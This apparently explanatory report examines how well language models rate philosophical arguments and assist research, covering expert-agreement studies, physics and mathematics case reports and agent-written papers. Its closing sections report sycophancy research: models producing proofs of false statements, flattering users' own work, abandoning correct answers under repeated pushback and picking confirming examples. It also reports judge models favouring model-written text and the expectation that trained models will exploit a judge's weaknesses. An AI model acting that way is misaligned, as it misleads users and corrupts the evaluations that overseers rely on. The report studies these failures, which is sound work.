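A model can't be expected to match Cooper's ratings more closely than a careful second expert does. The three experts who had rated many of the same critiques as Cooper were closer to her first ratings than the best model, GPT-5, but their loss still averaged about 0.15. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. On the critiques Cooper shared with Alexander Kastner, his loss was 0.159 and GPT-5's was 0.204. On those she shared with Linh Chi Nguyen, the losses were 0.151 for Nguyen and 0.211 for GPT-5.

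Cooper and colleagues also ran a rating test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated 43 and 23. At first, the raters didn't see each other's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements, and were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed.

Individual raters differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison favors the raters, because their own final ratings are part of the average and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion.

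Some of the improvement didn't require discussion. Cooper reread most of the critiques before the meetings, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges' ratings while rereading, but she felt they added little.

Most of the large disagreements came from different interpretations of a text, or from different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to a gap of at most 0.3, but three remained large:

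- In one case, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations of the text implausible.
- One position holds that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs just after birth. It finds it odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the raters found this intuition.
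- Another position demands that every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating people. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone who defends such a policy must already have taken this into account, and their overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

In another case, raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on its conclusion. This is what the thesis predicts, but it is a single case. The paper shows that experts can agree about arguments, but because it reports no ratings of the conclusions, it doesn't show how much more they agree about arguments than about conclusions. In a better test, every rater would rate both the argument and its conclusion.

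### One circle of raters

The four people who did most of the rating also co-wrote the paper. By 2026 all four worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and one of the positions they rated is a blog post by Oesterheld. People who have discussed the same problems for years may agree because they share assumptions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. The numbers in the paper also don't show that philosophy has any standard beyond such agreement.

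Raters' views of a conclusion can also influence how they rate the argument. If a position depends on a contested claim, such as that God exists, and the critique only denies that claim, the raters have to decide how plausible it is. Cooper and colleagues found these disagreements much less common than differences of interpretation, but that may be because the raters already had similar intuitions.

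A more varied group of raters would probably disagree about the student who lies to his dean. This objection to Definition 1 has a centrality of 1, because the definition is false if the student really is lying without intending to deceive. But someone who thinks his denial is a mere formality would give the objection a strength near 0, and no rubric can show that this rating is wrong.

The context that makes arguments easier to rate may also be missing. One position in the dataset is that choosing a deaf child during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to the view that an act can be wrong only if it harms some particular person. Many people find that view compelling at first, but there are well-known arguments against it, and the critique's strength depends on whether the rater assumes that the reader knows those arguments. Cooper and colleagues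 think such problems support the claim that context makes rating easier, since a longer position text would have made clear what to assume. But much philosophical writing leaves its context just as unclear.

### A test with counterexamples

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had a different group of people judge objections, on a task very close to the lying example. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had proposed, and the model judged the same 60.

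On average, the people accepted 32 per cent of the counterexamples as valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. A person and the model disagreed on 108 of the 300 individual verdicts, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that the model accepted. One definition required games to have rules, and the counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people replied that this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted the counterexample and appealed to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage.

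The people didn't agree very closely with one another either. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two of the raters gave the same verdict on 68 per cent of the counterexamples, but their kappa was only 0.30, because they would have agreed on more than half by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across the ten pairs of people, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between each person and Opus 4.5. By this measure the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, yet it accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as they did. Someone who uses such a judge to rank objections may get a reasonable order but will keep too many.

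This agreement is weaker than the thesis might suggest, since a counterexample to a one-sentence definition is an argument that comes with its context. The two studies use different statistics, so their levels of agreement aren't directly comparable. Cooper and colleagues also had a long rubric, hours of discussion, and many plainly bad critiques, which are easy to agree on.

Repeating the exchange did not help much. In chains that alternated among GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but Opus 4.5's ratings of the definitions' accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepted fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Most of the benefit of asking a model for objections to a definition therefore probably comes from the first few, and there is reason for suspicion when the definition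 begins to read like a list of exceptions.

### Whether judges recognize the author instead of the argument

Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the raters wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by telling the two apart. Authorship may also have influenced the raters, if they expected models to argue badly. Apart from some early ratings, they did not see who had written a critique, but they could often recognize a model's prose.

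A forum post, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, describes an experiment on this problem with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model from 2026. In one test, the researchers looked at 100 critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of the bad critique | Number | Qwen's average rating | Share that Qwen rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

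Qwen greatly overrated both groups, but it overrated the model-written critiques more. GPT-4.1 similarly preferred AI-assisted proposals in the study by Chen and colleagues. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers also scored AI-written project proposals about a point higher than human-written ones, while human reviewers showed no such bias. Qwen's larger error on model-written critiques may partly reflect how the critiques were chosen, since the dataset deliberately includes model-written ones that earlier judges had overrated.

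The researchers then trained Qwen further on a few hundred expert ratings. Afterwards, it rated none of the 100 bad critiques at 0.9 or higher, and across five different splits of the data it closed about half of its gap with Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so Qwen had not simply memorized their wording, though it might still rely on superficial features that survive rewording. Nearly all the ratings come from Cooper, so a model trained on them may learn to predict her ratings, which is useful only to the extent that her judgment is good.

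The researchers hope that such a judge can eventually help train models to produce better arguments, but they expect those models to exploit its weaknesses. The more a developer trains a model to score well with one judge, the less reliably that judge's ratings measure the quality of the model's arguments.

### Results from 2026

The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an excellent judge would probably score about 85.

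In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine this score with scores from two other tests. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index, a test of logical consistency for 20 per cent, and a test of decision theory, the study of rational choice, for the remaining 20 per cent. The consistency test checks, for example, that a model never considers two claims together more probable than one of them alone. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

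The index score doesn't show how closely Opus 5 agreed with the raters, because two fifths of the score comes from the other tests. A judge can raise a correlation over all the arguments just by rating one group of texts above another, a weakness noted earlier for GPT-5.5's ratings of theories.

The ranking loss is more informative on this point, although it can be affected too, because a model-written critique and a human-written one can target the same position. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050 when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.065 when it gave only a number. Both are lower than GPT-5's 0.080, but the tests used different selections of critiques, so the comparison is rough. The lower loss with written reasoning is consistent with the earlier finding about extended thinking, because the 2025 prompt already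 asked every model to reason step by step and extended thinking only added to that reasoning.

### Other expert ratings

Competitive debates are another source of judgments by experienced people. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 256 speeches from 32 debates at leading tournaments, with the official judges' scores and rankings. A model has to read eight seven-minute speeches and predict the results. The tests used older models (o1, GPT-4o and a version of Claude Haiku), which did poorly. These ratings come from many judges outside the AI safety world, which is an advantage over LMCA. But a debate judge scores a whole speech under competition rules, so a high score doesn't show that any particular argument in it is sound. Cooper and colleagues adapted 18 of their positions from these debates.

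Experts seem to agree only moderately about whole research proposals. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 model-written proposals had a correlation of 0.56. The three best model judges did about as well, correlating at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. But in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model judge of research ideas exceeded a correlation of 0.35 with scientists' ratings on any dimension. The studies of proposals and of single critiques differ too much in their raters, scales and ranges of quality to show that experts agree less about proposals, which would support the thesis.

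In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years, interviewed them annually, and had them rate anonymous answers by people and an AI system to philosophical questions. The participants thought the system was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge but poor at originality and working through opposing views. Sixteen people are too few to represent philosophers in general, and a rating doesn't show which of an answer's arguments the rater accepted.

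*FindTheFlaws* (2025) instead uses flawed solutions to difficult problems, in which experts have identified and confirmed an error. A judge passes by finding the known error rather than by agreeing with a rater's opinion. On some of these problems, particularly a set of medical questions, models did better than human experts. LMCA could not reveal such a result, because a model that judged arguments better than Cooper would lose points every time it disagreed with her, and its score would look like that of a slightly worse model.

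## Interviews and case reports

A score on LMCA measures how well a model rates arguments that somebody else has chosen, not whether a philosopher who talks with the model for an hour comes away with a better idea. To find out what people get from these conversations, researchers can interview them or read the accounts some have published of their own projects.

### What philosophers wanted in 2024

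In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments at doctoral universities in the United States. They chose philosophers with a wide range of interests, including ethics, political philosophy and philosophy of science. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, they asked how the philosophers develop ideas and whether language models could help. Philosophers who had barely used a model tried GPT-4 during the interview on a topic of their choice.

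Some of them thought models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know an unfamiliar topic. But none believed that the models of the time could reliably help with the parts of their work that require critical thinking. They described the models as "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". Ye and colleagues trace these complaints to a lack of two qualities:

- *Selfhood* means having lasting beliefs, perspectives and memories, and judging things consistently by them. The philosophers found that models presented every side of a question without taking one. When someone pointed out a mistake, a model apologized effusively and offered a correction that often missed the problem. Users could easily talk it into contradicting itself, and it forgot earlier sessions.
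- *Initiative* means setting one's own goals and pursuing them. The models waited for a question, but a philosopher at the start of a project often doesn't have a clear question yet. One philosopher complained that every conversation with a model was like an interview.

The philosophers' accounts of their own work explain why these qualities matter to them. Their ideas usually begin with something that bothers them in a conversation or a book, and they develop those ideas with colleagues who disagree, take intellectual risks and don't follow an agenda. A colleague has views of their own. A book can't respond to its reader, but it pursues its author's goals rather than the reader's, which Ye and colleagues count as a form of initiative. They conclude that a good tool for critical thinking needs selfhood, initiative or both, and propose three roles for future models:

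| | Low initiative | High initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Low selfhood** | Models of 2024 | Monitor |
| **High selfhood** | Respondent | Interlocutor |

In the lying example, a Respondent could treat the traditional definition as settled and object to Definition 2 on that basis. A Monitor would take no side but point out choices the person made without noticing, such as giving up claim 1 rather than one of the other two. An Interlocutor would defend a view over several weeks, change it only for a good reason, and perhaps ask why anyone needs a definition of lying at all.

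The scheme is a design proposal that Ye and colleagues derived from the same interviews it explains, so the interviews can't also confirm it. Some of the complaints are probably out of date, too. Developers can add memory between sessions to a product, and users can tell a model to take a side. Models have also become much better at rating arguments since GPT-4, though a model that rates arguments well isn't necessarily a good conversation partner. However, the philosophy scholars and students in the three-year study by Meng and colleagues had similar complaints about a newer system.

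Some objections would remain even if models improved. Several of the 21 philosophers said that thinking a problem through is valuable in itself and that nobody can speed it up. Some felt they could be the author of an idea only if the important judgments were their own. A philosopher with these views might reject a model because it produced excellent arguments. The interviews are good evidence about what philosophers want, but they don't show whether a model would improve a philosopher's papers.

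### A formula for gluons

Physicists have reported a much better experience with newer models, on a gluon problem whose answer they could calculate. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei together. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to compute how likely it is that certain incoming particles will produce certain outgoing ones. Each gluon has a plus or minus helicity, which is roughly the direction of its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon has minus helicity.

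Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected that the amplitude does not always vanish. The usual argument that it does requires a mathematical choice that becomes impossible when the momenta line up in a particular way. They can't line up like that in ordinary spacetime, but they can in a mathematical version of it with two dimensions of time. Guevara worked out the amplitudes for this case, but the expressions were extremely complicated, with 32 terms already for six gluons. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the physicists could not simplify them, and when they gave the problem to ChatGPT the previous spring, "it just fumbled".

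The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, had meanwhile joined OpenAI, and he invited Strominger to try its newer models. Strominger picked this problem because several people had tried and failed to solve it, but it was clear enough to explain to a model. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) report in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for any number of gluons in one special region, and that an internal OpenAI model then proved it in 12 hours.

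Apart from some standard factors, the formula for *n* gluons is a product of *n* − 2 simple terms:

amplitude = ½(*s*₁ + *t*₁) × ½(*s*₂ + *t*₂) × … × ½(*s*ₙ₋₂ + *t*ₙ₋₂).

Each *s* and *t* is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. A term is therefore 1 if both its signs are positive, −1 if both are negative, and 0 if they differ, so the whole amplitude can only be 1, −1 or 0. For six gluons, four short terms replace the original 32.

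The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing the paper. They compared the formula with an established method that builds each amplitude from smaller ones, and tested it against several conditions that any correct answer must satisfy, such as how the amplitude changes as the energy of one gluon approaches zero. It is not obvious from the formula that it meets any of these conditions, so meeting them all is strong evidence that it is correct. Later papers have cited the result, although a citation is not an independent check. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the argument to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) mentions the exception alongside the usual argument that such amplitudes vanish.

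GPT-5.2 Pro's exact contribution is less clear. Once someone has simplified the expressions for three, four, five and six gluons, the general pattern is fairly easy to see. The paper credits the model with the general formula, but uses only "we" when describing the simplification. The Gazette's account suggests that the model did the simplifying too, since the physicists had failed at it. If so, the model did the harder part, and the paper understates its contribution.

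OpenAI also has an interest in how people see this case. Lupsasca works there, and one of its vice-presidents, Kevin Weil, signed the paper on the company's behalf. Strominger finished the project as a guest of OpenAI. Lupsasca told the Harvard Gazette, the news service of Strominger's university, that this was "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". OpenAI's interest is a reason to be careful about the claim of significance and about the 12-hour proof, which outsiders could not repeat because only OpenAI had the model. It casts little doubt on the formula, which any specialist can recompute.

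### 630 results on the Collatz conjecture

Most projects don't get a week of checking by four specialists. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (Chang, 2026) describes a much larger body of work by one computer scientist and two models, Claude 4.6 and GPT 5.4 Thinking.

Lothar Collatz posed the problem in 1937. Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed it for all numbers up to at least 2⁶⁸, but nobody has proved it.

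The April 2026 version of Chang's paper runs to more than 200 pages and lists 630 results from about 1,014 computer scripts. The paper states that it does not prove the conjecture. Its main claims concern *almost all* numbers. For instance, Chang claims to prove that the starting numbers whose sequences might grow forever have density zero, which means that their share of all numbers up to *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. There could still be infinitely many of them. The perfect squares, for example, are infinite in number but also have density zero: they make up 0.1 per cent of the numbers up to a million and 0.0001 per cent of those up to a trillion. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, had already proved strong results about almost all numbers. The difficult step, which Chang leaves open, is to get from almost all numbers to every number.

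Chang directed the work as its "moderator". He estimates that over two days in April, Claude contributed 37 per cent, GPT 30 per cent and he himself 33 per cent. Such figures are hard to interpret, because an idea for a proof and a script that tests it can't be measured in the same unit.

Chang says the main theorems have complete proofs and labels some other results as computational observations. It is unclear whether any specialist has confirmed the proofs, so they should count as claims for now. Checking them would take a lot of work. Even the opening pages give two upper limits for the same sum of probabilities, 0.011 in one place and 0.0015 in another. Both can be correct, since a number below 0.0015 is also below 0.011, but a reader has to find out which limit the proof supports.

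After trying 29 mathematical approaches, Chang makes the paper's broadest claim, a "Paradigm Exhaustion Theorem" according to which every known framework for getting from almost all numbers to every number runs into an obstacle. But "every known framework" is not a mathematical object, so this can't be a theorem in the ordinary sense. It is a judgment about attempts by one person and two models, and an approach may have failed because they didn't apply it well. It is also unclear whether the paper brings the problem any closer to a solution, even if one accepts all 630 results. The introduction presents the work as reducing the conjecture to a single open statement, but according to the abstract, the remaining gap is no simpler than the part of the conjecture it came from.

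### Two papers that the experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents receive a good research question and then have to work largely alone. The test helps show which parts of a project people still had to supply in mid-2026, although it did not study joint work.

The questions came from two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data can detect that new data no longer resemble the data it started with. The papers' authors formulated the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access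 to the web. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

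The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too soon. In the persona project, an agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. In the other project, an agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The earlier audits found the same kind of unjustified premise in mathematical proofs, but no proof assistant would have caught this one.

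The agents also had other models review their drafts, and these reviews included many of the same objections that the human experts raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But the reviews listed serious flaws next to minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used better data and spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it still made many of the same mistakes.

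Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But they asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30 per cent chance of a weak acceptance or better, so failure was no great surprise. However, nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so the team did not just find what it expected.

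The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became locked into an early belief. They released many of the logs, but the logs alone aren't enough to settle this, because what counts as a lack of creativity is itself a conceptual question.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families. A family can contain a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average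 result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. People did little of the work in most cases, though someone edited a manuscript on the Riemann zeta function for readability.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that it claims include solutions to hundreds of open problems. It describes them as raw research data and warns that some of the results may contain errors. Mathematicians found errors almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The error rate across the whole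 release is unknown, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in so short a time, but the 17 withdrawn or revised so far are about 2 per cent of the total.

At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results in the AI manuscripts OpenAI released had a proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt said that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas welcomed the release as the start of a new era for mathematics. Melissa Lee said that a colleague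 could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

People also need to check that a Lean proof matches the written proof it supports. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for the motion of fluids, with a Lean proof to support it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two proofs don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, anyone who trusted the written proof because the Lean code ran without errors would have trusted a text that no computer had checked.

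Sometimes outsiders can't check a result. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes gluons, has a sound mathematical foundation. It did not publish the 1,147-page proof, and left five physicists to decide what to do with it. Until other mathematicians can read the proof, the announcement is evidence only that OpenAI believes the result.

### Checking a proof and judging a problem

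Each case has a part that someone can check by an agreed method and a part that still takes judgment.

| Case | What someone can check | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon formula | Whether it gives the right amplitudes | Whether these amplitudes matter to physics |
| Collatz paper | Whether each proof is valid | Whether the remaining gap is any easier than the original problem |
| Two AI papers | Whether the experiments ran and can be repeated | Whether they were the right experiments for the question |
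| 722 manuscripts | Whether a computer accepts the Lean proofs | Whether the problems were worth solving and the proofs help anyone understand them |

Even with a Lean proof, someone has to judge whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician cares about. The gluon physicists can be certain of their formula, but they say the role of their amplitudes in the wider theory "remains to be understood".

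In the gluon case, the physicists suspected the exception and chose the problem, and the model solved it. For the 722 manuscripts, the model may also have chosen some of the problems. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suspect that the model proposed them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, models can already find problems that experts consider worth discussing. But it is harder to establish that a model has chosen a problem well than that its proof is valid, and specialists may need years to find out which of the results they use.

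For someone trying to define lying, nearly everything belongs in the right-hand column. The successes in physics and mathematics are therefore weaker evidence about conceptual work than they first appear. The two rejected papers are probably closer to conceptual work, because the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. But the cases also differ in their models, budgets and people, so the task may not be the only reason some went better than others.

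### Missing failures and missing comparisons

People rarely write up a conversation with a model that led nowhere. We know that ChatGPT failed on the gluon problem in the spring only because a later model succeeded, which gave the physicists a reason to report the earlier failure. Companies also select what they publish. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called "a selection of ten results", and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

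The October release was more open, because OpenAI said roughly how many problems it had tried. It published about nine families of results for every 100 problems. This is not a success rate, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor and some of the published ones may be wrong. Sutherland wants the company to publish the model's failures as well as its 722 successes. A list of the unsolved problems would show mathematicians where models are weak.

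Selection can also make peer review misleading. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If a weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A 10 per cent chance may be plausible, because conference decisions depend heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

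A case report also can't show what people would have done without the model. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette, "Maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," but added that they might never have found it. The model's contribution would be much more valuable in the second case. He found the experience exhilarating and at one point felt that he was working with a creative person, but this is weak evidence of the model's contribution, since he also called that feeling "all psychological".

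Of the four cases, only the study by Kirgis and colleagues includes a human comparison, because the original authors had already written papers on the same questions. But it compares agents that worked largely alone with people who had months, so it doesn't show whether those authors would have written better papers, or finished sooner, if they had left the engineering to the agents and made the decisions about data and experiments themselves.

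## Errors that the collaboration itself produces

A person or a model working alone can miss a false premise, but working together can add another kind of error because each reacts to the other. The model adapts its answers to what the user seems to believe, and the user may take its agreement as independent support and stop looking for mistakes.

### Proofs of false statements

Sycophancy covers several behaviours. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers have variously measured whether a model agrees with false factual claims, takes the user's side in personal conflicts, supports the user's political views, or fails to question the user's description of a situation. A model can do one of these often and another rarely, so a single percentage can't describe how sycophantic it is.

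Mathematics offers the cleanest test, because whether a statement is true does not depend on what the user thinks. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from high-school competitions held in 2025 and had GPT-5-mini turn each into a plausible but false statement. One problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version asks for a proof that a nonzero one exists, although none does. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad refined the altered statements and discarded the bad ones, which left 504. Ten models then received these statements, and a model judge recorded whether each reply identified the statement as false or "proved" it. The judge had matched human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250 replies.

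GPT-5 did best but still produced proofs of 29.0 per cent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2 per cent. On the harder problems that require a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 47.7 per cent when it had failed to solve the original problem and 21.5 per cent when it had solved it.

The first figure may reflect inability more than sycophancy, since a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to detect that someone has altered it. The second is better evidence of sycophancy. In about a fifth of the cases where GPT-5 could prove the true statement, it also gave a supposed proof of the false one. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

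Nobody can label a user's claim on a conceptual question false in advance, but researchers can check whether a model's assessment of a text changes with what the user says about it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. The table shows how often the remark made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. If the remark had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

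| The user's remark | Default model | Model told to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The figures omit ties, so they don't show how often the feedback changed. Another model, GPT-4o, rated which feedback was more positive. But the pattern is strong enough that someone who asks about "my definition of lying" will probably get more positive feedback than someone who asks about "this definition", even when the definition is the same.

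### How true examples mislead

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a model can mislead even a perfectly rational user just by choosing examples that fit what the user already believes. This requires no flattery or false statements, so a user who has learned to ignore compliments can still be misled.

Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks two rules are equally likely to be behind them, a narrow one, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad one, "even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten random examples of the broad rule fits the narrow one. A chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If this were a random example of the true rule, it would be ten times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the person would be right to raise their confidence in the narrow rule from 50 to 91 per cent. A second such example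 would raise it to 99 per cent.

But if the chatbot picked the numbers because they fit the person's guess, it would have offered 8, 10, 12 whichever rule was true. The examples then contain no information about the rule, and the person should have stayed at 50 per cent.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Write *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for the probability that a person gives to hypothesis *h* after the first evidence *d*₀, and let *d*₁ be an example that the chatbot chose to fit the person's guess. Averaged over the guesses people might make and the examples they might receive,

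expected *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The group therefore gets no closer to the truth, but each person who keeps receiving examples becomes more certain of their own guess.

In a test of this, 557 people had three rounds with GPT-5.1-Chat to discover a rule. The first example was always 2, 4, 6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (scale of 0 to 100) |
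|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them, 11.8 per cent of participants found the rule. That is no worse than the default, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the praise.

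The task took about five minutes and had one right answer, and more people dropped out of the group with random examples than out of the others. The mechanism should still apply to conceptual work. If a person asks whether lying is asserting what one believes to be false, a model can list a dozen liars who did that. Every case would be genuine, but the list would leave out the actor on stage, who says things he believes to be false without lying.

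### Giving way, and why users like it

A user who keeps disagreeing puts more pressure on a model than one who states a view once. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly challenge GPT-5.4-mini's answers to 3,160 questions from a test of truthfulness, each time supporting a wrong or alternative answer. By the end, the default model was right on 59.6 per cent. It was right on 81.9 per cent when instructed to put accuracy first, and on 8.7 per cent when instructed to agree with the user. All versions scored between 53 and 55 per cent on a test of general knowledge without pressure, so the instructions changed which answers the model kept but had little effect on its general knowledge.

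This is drift towards the user's view, and it can happen quickly, since most first changes of answer came in the early turns. Drift is harder to recognize on a conceptual question, because a model that drops its objection after the user replies may be responding to a good argument or only to the user's persistence, and the transcript can look the same in both cases.

Models may also drift towards the conventional view, but the evidence for this is indirect. The models' theories about inequality research clustered much more tightly than people's did, but none of these experiments followed an unusual idea through a long conversation. Such drift could happen when someone leaves the intent to deceive out of their definition of lying and asks a model to polish the draft five times. Most texts about lying mention that intent, so one of the rewrites could put it back without the person noticing.

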